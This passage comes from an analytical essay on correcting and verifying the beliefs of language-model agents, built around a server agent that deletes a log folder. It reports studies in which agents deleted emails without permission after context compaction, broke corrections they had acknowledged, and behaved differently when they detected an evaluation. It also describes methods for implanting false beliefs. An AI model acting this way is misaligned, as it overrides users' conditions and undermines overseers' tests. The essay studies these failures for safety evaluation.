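The decisions also differed. Smolin and Wilder's models made one decision at a time, whereas a move in the grid is good only if it leads towards the key, the door and the goal. In the repeated games, the models had to keep revising their beliefs, and by round 10 the decoded revisions matched those required by probability theory less than half as well as they had at the start. More options can also widen the gap between beliefs and actions. GPT-5.4 mini could have earned more by acting on its own stated beliefs in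 8.5 percent of matrix games with two actions and 28.1 percent of those with three.

It also matters whether the agent has to infer the relevant fact or can read it. In the kidney problems, the hard part is estimating the chance of disease, and each decision then takes one comparison. In the grid, the facts are given and the hard part is using them to plan a route, which an agent can fail to do even if it reports the walls perfectly. In the matrix games, inferring a fact and then making a simple comparison can also go wrong, at least for weaker models that have to answer immediately.

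So the findings are compatible. A strong agent might give a sensible probability that the backup is running, accept bets that match it, and still delete the folder in the middle of a long maintenance job. None of these studies tested for this combination. Agents now in use are much more capable than gpt-oss-20b, so they may not walk into walls at the same rate.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares all the stand-ins in the same run of a capable agent that uses tools. That would require researchers to record the assumptions the agent writes in its plan, question copies of it with the same context, read its activations at the same step, and observe what it does. The grid study comes closest, but its model was small, and the reports were answers to the researchers' questions. An agent might answer a question about the backup correctly without mentioning it in its plan.

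The comparison should also include facts that the researchers have misled the agent about, because answers and probes that agree when the agent is right may disagree when it is wrong. Suppose an agent's answers and a probe are each right about the backup 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. They will agree in 82 percent of cases, but when the answer is wrong, the probe will share the error only 10 percent of the time. A user who saw the high rate of agreement might treat the two as interchangeable, even though they would usually disagree about the mistakes that reconciliation is meant to find.

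### When a true belief does not explain the act

Model reconciliation assumes that the agent's plan is the best one in the agent's own model, so that the belief-action gap is zero. This holds for a planner, which computes its plan from the model. With a language-model agent, the gap may be positive. A full explanation then fails even if every statement in it is true, because a user who accepted all of the agent's beliefs and preferences would still see a better plan.

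A shorter explanation might satisfy the user anyway, which is worse. Suppose the agent believes that the status page lists the backup as active and that the newest copy is three weeks old. Together, these beliefs support copying the folder, but the agent deletes it. If the explanation mentions only the status page, it reports that belief correctly and the deletion looks reasonable, so the user doesn't learn that the agent acted against its beliefs as a whole.

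An explanation is monotonic if the plan still looks right whatever the user later learns about the agent's model. Requiring this would rule out the explanation here. No monotonic explanation exists when the gap is positive, because learning the agent's whole model would make the plan look wrong again. But checking this requires knowing the agent's other beliefs, which the user doesn't know.

In the simplest case, the agent reports that the backup is off, the user agrees, and the agent deletes the folder of logs anyway. They already agree about the backup, so there is no difference in belief about it to reconcile. The agent may regard the logs as worthless, in which case the user should explain that they matter. Or it may value the logs but have failed to infer that deleting them without a backup would lose them. Repeating that the backup is off probably wouldn't help much then, and the user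 would do better to have the agent reason through the command again, or to block the command until a copy exists.

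## Do an agent's beliefs stay the same from one context to another?

Suppose the user tells the agent that the backup is off, and the agent copies the log folder before deleting it. A week later the disk is full again, so the user opens a new session and makes the same request. Model reconciliation assumes that the agent that accepts a correction is the same one that acts later. That holds for a planner, which reads the same corrected file both times. A language-model agent has the same weights in both sessions, but the correction was only in the first session's context.

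### What the user has been talking to

Anyone who credits a language model with beliefs has to decide which entity has them. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) that users talk to "quasi-agents", virtual entities that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and are tied to the memory of a conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain how Chalmers decides what an agent's beliefs belong to. The model itself is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across conversations for one set of beliefs to fit. The hardware doesn't fit either, because a single conversation may pass through computers in several cities while each computer serves many users. A virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs on one conversation, comes closer, but some services switch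 models halfway through. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this concentrates on mechanics and sidesteps the interesting questions, but the mechanics are the useful part for someone trying to correct an agent.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread. As a network reads, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them when it writes later ones. These results can include plans that aren't in the transcript. When Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, its activations represented the final word, "rabbit", before the line began. If a different model took over after "His hunger", it couldn't use Claude's stored results and would have to compute its own from the transcript. It would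 have those two words but not the plan, and might well choose another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other. A server agent that had decided to copy the folder, but hadn't yet written this down, could also lose its plan if a different model took over.

They add two candidates based on personas, the stable characters a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, it is the machinery in the model that produces a persona, wherever that persona appears. Their example is "Aura", a character that claims to be conscious and tends to emerge in long conversations about the model's experience. In a small experiment, they took such a conversation and edited only the stored results for the model's own earlier turns.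 The model had answered "who are you?" with "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten before the edit, and it called itself a language model every time afterwards.

Beckmann and Butlin do not choose between the virtual instance view and the two persona views. They accept that, on the model-persona view, a single mind can believe opposite things at once if two users have told it opposite things. So even if the assistant in next week's session is the same mind as this week's, it won't know that the backup is off. Whichever view is right, the correction can affect a later action only if it is in the context or has changed the weights.

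### Five trains of thought about one patient

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's belief depends on the particular instance. For 30 cases from each of their three domains, they asked a model to reason about the uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, without requiring a number. They sampled five passages of reasoning per case and asked for a probability five separate times after each passage, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

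The reported statistic, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in answers to one case that comes from differences between the passages of reasoning. For example, if an agent reasons twice about whether a backup is running and gives two answers after each passage, the statistic is the share of the variation among the four answers that comes from differences between the two passages.

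| What the passage dwells on | First answer | Second answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The status page | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| The age of the newest copy | 50% | 70% | 60% |

The overall average is 70. The four answers differ from it by 0, 20, 20 and 0 points, so their variance is (0 + 400 + 400 + 0) / 4 = 200. Each passage's average differs from it by 10 points, which gives a variance of 100. The passages therefore account for 100 / 200, or half, of the variation. (With so few answers, a statistician would also correct for chance differences between the averages.)

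Smolin and Wilder also found a value of about 0.5 for the two models they tested, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. The statistic doesn't measure how large the variation is, since answers that all fell between 89 and 91 percent could also give a value of 0.5. But the differences were large enough that evidence from a different run was generally a poorer guide to the model's answers than evidence from the same run. Evidence from a different run still helped, so instances with the same weights seem to start from similar beliefs and then reason to somewhat different ones.

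### What a long conversation does

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether an instance's views change as its context grows. They recorded a model's view on a question, gave it something to do, then asked again. Some models debated another model, or faced one that was trying to persuade them, for up to ten rounds. Others read long political texts or researched a topic online. The researchers measured stated views and also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a view. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism.

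The table gives the percentage of views that changed for two of the models. The persuasion figures are for attempts that relied on relevant facts.

| Activity | GPT-5, stated view | GPT-5, action | Claude Sonnet 4, stated view | Claude Sonnet 4, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Persuasion | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Reading | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Research | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

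The agents' stated views and actions both changed, but not always together. Persuasion changed GPT-5's statements far more than its actions, while the reverse was true for Claude. Stated views mostly changed in the first few rounds, whereas actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A user who asks the agent about backups early in a session could therefore miss a later change in what it does.

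These models are from 2025, and the questions were about moral dilemmas, safety and politics, on which a model may have no firm view. Beliefs about a server might be more stable. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested factual questions on Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to distinguish true from false answers, then replayed scripted conversations to the model. In one, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After that conversation, the model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 percent to zero, and the probe rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. Accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

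When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's reading flipped back and forth as the model switched sides. A story that was plainly fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing what it believed in any deeper sense. They tested only a few conversations, most of them unusual, so the flips may not occur during routine work such as server maintenance. Still, a probe that worked at the start of a session could give reversed readings by the end.

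An agent's beliefs can also drift back to what is usually true. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked a series of questions about a past period often gave present-day facts, even when earlier turns contained correct historical answers. Similarly, an agent that has read that this server's backup is off might later act as if it were on, as it is for most servers.

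### When a change is justified

A defender of language-model agents could rightly say that much of this variation is appropriate. An agent that has read "the backup is off" should believe something different from one that hasn't, and an agent whose beliefs were the same in every context could never learn anything. The goal of reconciliation should therefore be beliefs that change when the evidence does, and by about the right amount.

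For a fact about a server, it is sometimes possible to calculate the right amount. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that the backup is running. It then runs a check that correctly reports a stopped backup 95 percent of the time and wrongly reports a running one as stopped 5 percent of the time. If the check reports that the backup has stopped, the probability that it is running should fall to

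(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

A second, independent check with the same result should lower the answer from 0.32 to about 0.02. But if a colleague merely quotes the first check again, the answer should stay at 0.32. An agent that drops to 0.02 after hearing the same report twice is responding to repetition rather than new evidence. The *BeliefShift* benchmark includes tests that distinguish evidence-based revision from drift under conversational pressure (*BeliefShift*, 2026).

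Researchers can also change something that isn't evidence for or against a belief and see whether the belief changes. Smolin and Wilder's five passages all concerned the same patient profile, so the patient's data can't justify the differences between them, though one passage may reflect a detail that another leaves out. The two sides of the argument about consciousness also had the same facts available.

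The opposite test is to remove the evidence and see whether the change goes away. Geng and colleagues masked the sentences in their political texts that were most relevant to each question. With 200 sentences masked, conservative texts still changed Grok 4's stated view in 90 percent of cases, and the researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. But showing Grok 4 only those 200 sentences also changed its view in 90 percent of cases, so the information alone may have been enough. People also disagree about how far a good argument should move someone on abortion or gun control. The same test would be more informative on a server, where researchers could delete only the line that reports the backup's status.

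### Where to put the correction

Suppose the user's correction was "the nightly backup is off, so copy the logs before you delete them". Whether a later instance receives it depends on where it was stored.

| Stored in | After a summary of the history | In a new session | With a second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Only if the summary includes it | No | Only if the first agent passes it on |
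| A memory file | If the agent reads the file again | If the agent reads the file | If both agents use the same file |
| The weights | Yes | Yes | If it runs on the same trained model |

The correction can get lost even within one session. When a conversation approaches the maximum length the model can take, software replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever the summary omits no longer reaches the model. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction instruction used by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which calls for a handoff to "another LLM that will resume the task". That wording is fair even when the same model continues, because it is in much the same position as a second agent reading the first one's notes.

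Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the user's condition. In a broader test with conversations of about 100,000 tokens, summaries kept an average of 17 percent of the conditions the researchers had inserted. They kept at most 29 percent of conditions that occurred naturally in coding tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries usually keep what an agent needs to finish its task and tend to drop limits on how to do it. In the log folder example, a summary would probably keep "free up space by deleting old logs" but might drop "copy them first".

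Wang and colleagues also built a tool that kept over 90 percent of such conditions by storing them separately and adding them back after each summary. But even when they restated the condition after compaction in the email experiment, the agent deleted messages without permission in 13 of the 100 sessions.

In a new session, the correction has to come from a memory file. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a project had two interchangeable login modules, and only a note from an earlier session recorded which one the team had approved. Agents in a new session repeated the mistake of using the other module every time they lacked the note, and never when they had it. A stronger model did no better than a weaker one, because the team's decision couldn't be inferred from the code.

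Notes can carry an agent's beliefs from one context to another only if the agent reads them. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding agent that had four relevant notes and instructions about using its memory, yet never consulted it in 114 turns. Software can avoid this by putting the notes into the context automatically, but the agent still has to follow them. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) took corrections users had given coding agents and tested whether six models followed them in later tasks. With no access to the corrections, the models complied 32 percent of the time. A memory system that retrieved past corrections raised this to 43 percent, and putting every rule into the context raised it to 55 percent. Compliance reached 70 percent when a checker compared the agent's work with each rule. The models sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it.

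A memory file also preserves the user's mistakes. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users make doubtful claims in one chat, then ask related questions in a new one. The later answers relied on the claim in 68 percent of runs if the agent had saved it and 36 percent if it hadn't. Agents may be more likely to save claims they already find plausible, which would explain part of the difference. In 39 percent of runs, the saved note stated the claim with more authority than the user had. If the user is wrong about the backup, or somebody switches it back on next month, the note needs correcting too. Mao and colleagues found that editing the note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, but it reduced failures only from about 37 to 31 percent.

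Training the correction into the weights would avoid the retrieval problem, but it would affect every user of the model, and "the nightly backup is off" would be false for those whose backups are running. A general rule such as "check for a copy before deleting anything" would suit training better, though even narrow training can have wide effects. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes a folder. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner.

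## Can anyone verify that an implicit model has been updated?

Users will want to know whether a correction worked, wherever they store it. With a planner, they can read the changed line in the file and run the planner again.

A language-model agent has no explicit model in which the user can read the update. If the correction is in the context, the user can see it, but this shows only that somebody gave it to the agent. If the correction is in the weights, nobody can read it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) compares a system that merely carries information to snow with animal tracks in it. We can learn about the local wildlife from the snow, but the snow knows nothing. The user can detect an update to an implicit model only through its effects, and so has to decide which effects to look for.

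### Acknowledging, acting and letting go

Suppose the agent replies "Understood, the backup is off" and copies the folder. It has acknowledged the correction and acted on it once, but the user can't conclude from this that it will keep acting on it or that it no longer relies on its old belief about the backup.

In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash ambiguous requests and then clarified them. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the clarification 93.5 percent of the time but revised their work only 86.4 percent of the time, so in at least 7 percent of cases they acknowledged the clarification without revising their work. In writing tasks, they revised their work more often (94.3 percent) than they acknowledged the clarification (84 percent).

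Traces of the old interpretation also survived in the final work, especially in code, where an early assumption can shape a program's structure. For example, a server agent corrected halfway through writing a clean-up script might add a step to copy the log folder but leave another part that still depends on the backup. When Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild its answer, the traces disappeared and the success rate rose from 17.5 to 27.5 percent. The test was small, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the grading.

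An old value can also still influence a model after an explicit correction. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) used texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and measured how likely models were to continue "To confirm, the meeting is on" with each day. In the control texts, Thursday was the day of a dinner instead. In eight of nine models, the odds of the old day against the correct one were about 1.8 to 10 times higher than in the control. The correction hadn't fully cancelled the earlier statement, although the models may still have usually answered "Monday".

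An agent may do what the user wants while its reasoning still contradicts the correction. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers planted false beliefs about the user's request in a small reasoning model, for example that the user wanted a haiku only in French. When the user objected in general terms, the model kept to French. When the user corrected that specific point, it switched to English, but its written reasoning still contained the false belief. The paper illustrates each kind of planted belief with one representative run, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

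Acting on a correction immediately is weak evidence that an agent believes it, because models go along with most of what is in their context. In one condition of *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a text at least 94 percent of the time even though it conflicted with their training.

### How deep a belief goes

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) proposes a more demanding standard called belief depth. A newly introduced belief is deep to the extent that the model uses it in related tasks (generality), maintains it when scrutinized or challenged (robustness), and represents it internally the way it represents ordinary knowledge.

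One of their examples is the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test generality, they ask the model to write code for a smart oven without mentioning the claim, and check which temperature it uses. To test robustness, they have a second language model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. To test internal representation, they train a probe to separate true from false general-knowledge statements, then apply it to statements about baking.

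The researchers compared three ways of introducing 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The first and simplest was prompting. Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective. The second was AlphaEdit, which directly edits selected weights to link a subject to a new answer. In the third, synthetic document finetuning, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, and the researchers trained Llama on them together with ordinary web pages.

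| Method | Related tasks | Challenge | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Uses all but the most absurd facts | Often gives them up | Passes the ordinary probe, fails a stricter one |
| Direct editing | Seldom uses the facts | Gives them up | Poor |
| Synthetic documents | Uses all but the most absurd facts | Keeps most of them | Passes the ordinary probe, and the stricter one for the most plausible facts |

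For the stricter test, the researchers put 20 true and 20 false facts into a smaller model and trained a probe to tell them apart. The probe identified most of the false ones. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the model disbelieved them, because the probe may have detected quirks of the synthetic documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

Of the three methods, prompting is the closest to a user's correction, so its result matters most here. The prompted model wrote code and made estimates as if the false fact were true. But when the researchers told it that it had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, it often reverted to the true fact. The ordinary probe results gave no sign that this would happen, because the probe had classified the prompted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false.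 In the log folder case, an agent could copy the folder, plan other jobs around the missing backup and pass a probe test, then drop the belief when someone questions it.

### Belief or pretence

One explanation is that the prompted model was only playing along. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish believing from imagining by what counts as a mistake. It is a mistake to believe falsely that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, but not to imagine it. An agent might similarly treat the backup as off for the sake of the conversation without forming a belief about whether it is.

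Slocum and colleagues checked whether their tests could distinguish belief from pretence. They told an unmodified model to pretend that false facts were true, and it scored well on direct questions, so those questions can't separate the two. Its score fell sharply when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. It also dropped many of the facts in scenarios where acting on them would cause real harm, whereas the model trained on synthetic documents more often kept them.

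A tester could raise the stakes to check whether an agent really believes the logs have no other copy. Suppose copying the log folder would delay an urgent software release by an hour. An agent that holds the belief has a reason to accept the delay, while one that is merely humouring the user has much less reason to. The test works only if the agent also cares about the logs, so if it skips the copy, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the belief or doesn't care about losing them.

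### Do true corrections fare better?

The collapse of prompted beliefs is less worrying than it sounds because all the facts in the main comparison were false. A model that returns to 350°F when asked to think from first principles is right to do so. "The nightly backup is off" is different because it is true and an agent can't work out the state of a particular server from first principles. The agent's only reason to doubt it is that most servers have backups.

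Some evidence suggests that true corrections do better. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) gave models advice about questions they had already answered, with their earlier reasoning still in the context.

| Advice | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice after a wrong answer | Fixes 23.3% | Fixes 71.4% |
| Wrong advice after a correct answer | Overturns 1.9% | Overturns 20.5% |

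Correct advice was far more effective than wrong advice, and both worked better with a reason. Correct advice without a reason fixed 80.2 percent of the wrong answers when the earlier reasoning was not shown. So an agent that has just argued for deleting the logs may resist the statement "the backup is off" but accept "the backup is off because we cancelled the contract in March".

However, the study measured only whether the answer changed, not whether the model would keep the new answer when challenged later. A model may also be able to check a reason about a general question against what it already knows, but a true and a false story about a backup contract can sound equally plausible.

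An agent on a server can run a check, and models respond strongly to what their tools return, whether or not it is true. In another experiment by Slocum and colleagues, models with an implanted false belief largely gave it up when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. When the search instead returned a detailed account of the falsehood, unmodified models often went along with it, although they had previously known the truth. Search results had a stronger effect than the same text in the model's instructions. An outdated status page could therefore outweigh a user's true correction.

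### Training a model to believe its prompt

If prompted beliefs are shallow, developers could try to train models to hold them more deeply. Sutradhar and Roger tried this by putting a fact in a special tag at the start of the prompt and training a model on documents that assumed the fact was true. They used up to 10,000 facts, nearly all false, so that the model would learn to believe whatever the tag contained. They then tested the model on new false facts.

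The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

The beliefs held up less well under push-back. A simulated user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The trained model still asserted the false fact at the end of 47 percent of conversations, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model.

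The researchers also used the Jacobian lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared among the top ten words for an activation. Just after the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. The trained model averaged about 0.01 for both, so these readings gave no sign that it was treating the false facts as false. But they didn't predict which facts the trained model would keep under push-back (the correlation was 0.03), so an agent may still abandon a fact when somebody objects, even if its activations show no doubt.

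Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded responses for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. The share of conversations in which the model kept the fact under push-back rose to 55 percent, and the belief rate rose too. They warn that this training makes the belief rate harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the tag. The measure can be badly misleading. In one failed training run, the model reached a perfect belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning.

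The same warning would apply to a company that trained its agents to pass tests of whether they had accepted a correction. The agents' scores would improve even if they had learned only what a good answer looks like, so the company would also need tests it had not used in training.

The belief rate is also too strict in one respect for judging a user's correction. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts about 90 percent of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt in at most 20 percent of cases. Sutradhar and Roger count the cases where it cited the prompt as failures because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. A user who has corrected a server agent should be happy to read "you told me the backup is off, so I copied the folder first", because they can also see from it where to look if the information is out of date.

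### What sixty passes show

Suppose a tester corrects the agent, asks it to free up disk space on 60 test servers, and finds that it copies the logs every time. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 60 passes in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 5 percent. An agent that cleared a folder every week and failed at just under that rate would still lose two or three folders a year. The tester would need 299 passes without a failure to lower the bound to 1 percent, and nearly 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 percent.

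The bound holds only for situations like those in the sample. If the tester used six servers and tested each ten times, the repeats may add little information, and six independent passes bound the failure rate only at about 39 percent. If every test came directly after the correction, the result is weak evidence of what the agent will do three hours later.

Sixty passes are also consistent with several explanations of what the agent has learned. Under each explanation below, the agent would copy the log folder every time.

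| What the agent may have learned | A test that could tell |
|---|---|
| The nightly backup is off | Mention that the backup is on again: it should stop making extra copies |
| This user wants old logs kept | Ask it to delete an old database export: it wouldn't copy that first |
| Copy the folder whenever the user mentions backups | Mention that the backup is on again: it would still copy |
| Be careful when the task looks like a test | Give it a task that looks like ordinary work: it would delete the folder |

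More tests of the same kind can't show whether the agent has learned that the backup is off or that the user wants old logs kept. Suppose the tester starts out thinking these are equally likely. After 60 passes they are still equally likely, because both accounts predicted every result. A single request to delete the database export can help separate them. If an agent that believes the backup is off would copy the export 95 percent of the time, and one that only wants to keep logs would do so 10 percent of the time, then seeing a copy raises the probability that the agent believes the backup is off from 0.5 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.90.

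Research on editing weights shows that such rival accounts can be right. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues edited models to change the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, to English. The edited models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", the usual measure of success. But they also tended to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The edits seem to have linked a name to a word instead of teaching the model a fact. All nine editing methods failed this test on all four datasets. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) also found that success rates dropped sharply when researchers tested models with prompts other than those used for the edit.

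Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that if two hypotheses about a model predict the same results in every test an evaluator can run, those results cannot show which is correct, however differently the model would behave elsewhere. His argument is about whether a model has good values, but it applies equally to beliefs. The problem is especially likely when a model can detect that it is being tested. As a demonstration, he trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently when they were missing. He accepts that tests can still find failures and put limits on them under the tested conditions.

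### Do we know other people's beliefs any better?

A natural reply is that this standard would also rule out knowing what our colleagues believe. If we tell a system administrator that the backup is off, and they nod and copy the folder, we conclude that they believe us without running 60 trials or scanning their brain. A few words and actions are usually enough to infer what someone believes.

I think this reply is right that verification doesn't require certainty. Belief depth is a matter of degree, and a user can ask for more or less of it depending on the stakes. But a few observations are stronger evidence about a colleague than about a language model, because we can already rule out most of the strange ways a colleague's update could fail. Nobody who had learned that Darrieux's mother tongue was English would go on to say that it wasn't. An administrator who copies the logs because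 the backup is off will probably worry about the database too, and will probably still know about the backup tomorrow. Researchers have found failures of all these kinds in language models, so it is weaker evidence when a model agrees and copies the logs.

In some respects, an agent is easier to test than a person, because a tester can rerun it from the same starting point and it won't remember the earlier runs. With enough varied tests, we could have better evidence about an agent's belief than any we have about a colleague's.

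The assurance needed depends on the possible loss. Showing that the failure rate is below 5 percent may be enough for clearing temporary files that the server can recreate, but not for deleting the only copy of a year's audit logs. For the logs, having a program block the deletion until a copy exists would take less work than running 3,000 tests.

### A protocol for the log folder

After changing a model's answer to one statement, such as "A viper is a vertebrate", Hase and colleagues check rewordings of it, statements that follow from it ("A viper has a brain"), similar statements that don't depend on it ("A viper is venomous") and unrelated ones ("Chile is a country"). A tester could run the same checks on copies of the user's server and later challenge the changed answer, as in the work on belief depth.

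| Step | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Related tasks | Upgrade the database on the same server | Make a copy of the data first |
| Reworded cases | "Get rid of last year's logs" | Copy them, then delete them |
| Later challenge | A colleague writes, "I'm pretty sure the backup is fine" | Check, or keep making copies |
| Unrelated beliefs | Clear logs on a second server whose backup works | Delete them without an extra copy |

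Before these tests, the tester should run the agent without the correction to confirm that it deletes the folder without making a copy. In some runs, the tester should also replace the correction with an irrelevant note. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study in which, in over 60 percent of cases, adding an unrelated passage made models abandon answers learned in training, so the agent might change its behaviour for reasons that have nothing to do with the backup.

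During the check, the correction also has to be stored where it will be in normal use. A fresh instance may never have received the correction, even though questioning it may seem like a more independent check. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested a policy of rechecking answers in fresh contexts on two small models. The policy reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none, but on a separate set of genuine corrections, it also reduced correct answers from 163 in 200 to none.

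Testing the agent on related tasks shows whether it uses the correction beyond the command that prompted it. These tasks should include finishing any script the agent began before the correction, since Lin and colleagues found the most traces of old assumptions in code. They should also include tasks where the missing backup matters only indirectly, such as estimating how much data the company would lose if the disk failed tonight. Success shows that the agent applies the correction in these tasks, but not that it believes the correction, since prompted models also used false facts in related tasks and then gave them up.

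Reworded cases test whether the agent responds to the meaning of the correction or to particular words. Some should reverse the meaning, as in "the backup is not off", because an agent that had only linked the word "backup" with copying would fail those. A tester can't try every wording, so an agent that passes may still fail to see that the correction applies when a request comes as a terse error message.

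The later challenge should come after the agent has done other work, and it needs two versions. In the first, somebody casts doubt on the correction without giving evidence, as the colleague in the table does. In the second, the backup software reports that it completed a backup last night, and the agent finds the new copy when it looks. The agent should keep the correction in the first version and give it up in the second. An agent that follows whoever wrote last will fail the first, and one that applies the correction out of habit will fail the second. Passing both shows that the agent responds sensibly to these two kinds of message, but not how it would respond to a cleverer argument, or whether the old belief still has some influence that no command has revealed.

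If the tester divides 60 runs equally among the four steps, each step gets only 15. A perfect score on one step bounds its failure rate at about 18 percent, so the tester should use most of the runs on the steps where a failure would do the most damage.

Checking unrelated beliefs shows whether the correction has spread too far. An agent that now copies everything before deleting it, even on servers with working backups, is safe but will soon fill the disks it was supposed to clear. The tester can check the beliefs most likely to change, but can't check every belief, and damage can appear in beliefs that have little to do with the correction. Sutradhar and Roger trained models on documents about a single false fact, then asked them whether various invented things, such as the "Ondari River", were real. On average, the original model gave these things a 1 percent chance of being real, and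 the trained models gave them 34 percent.
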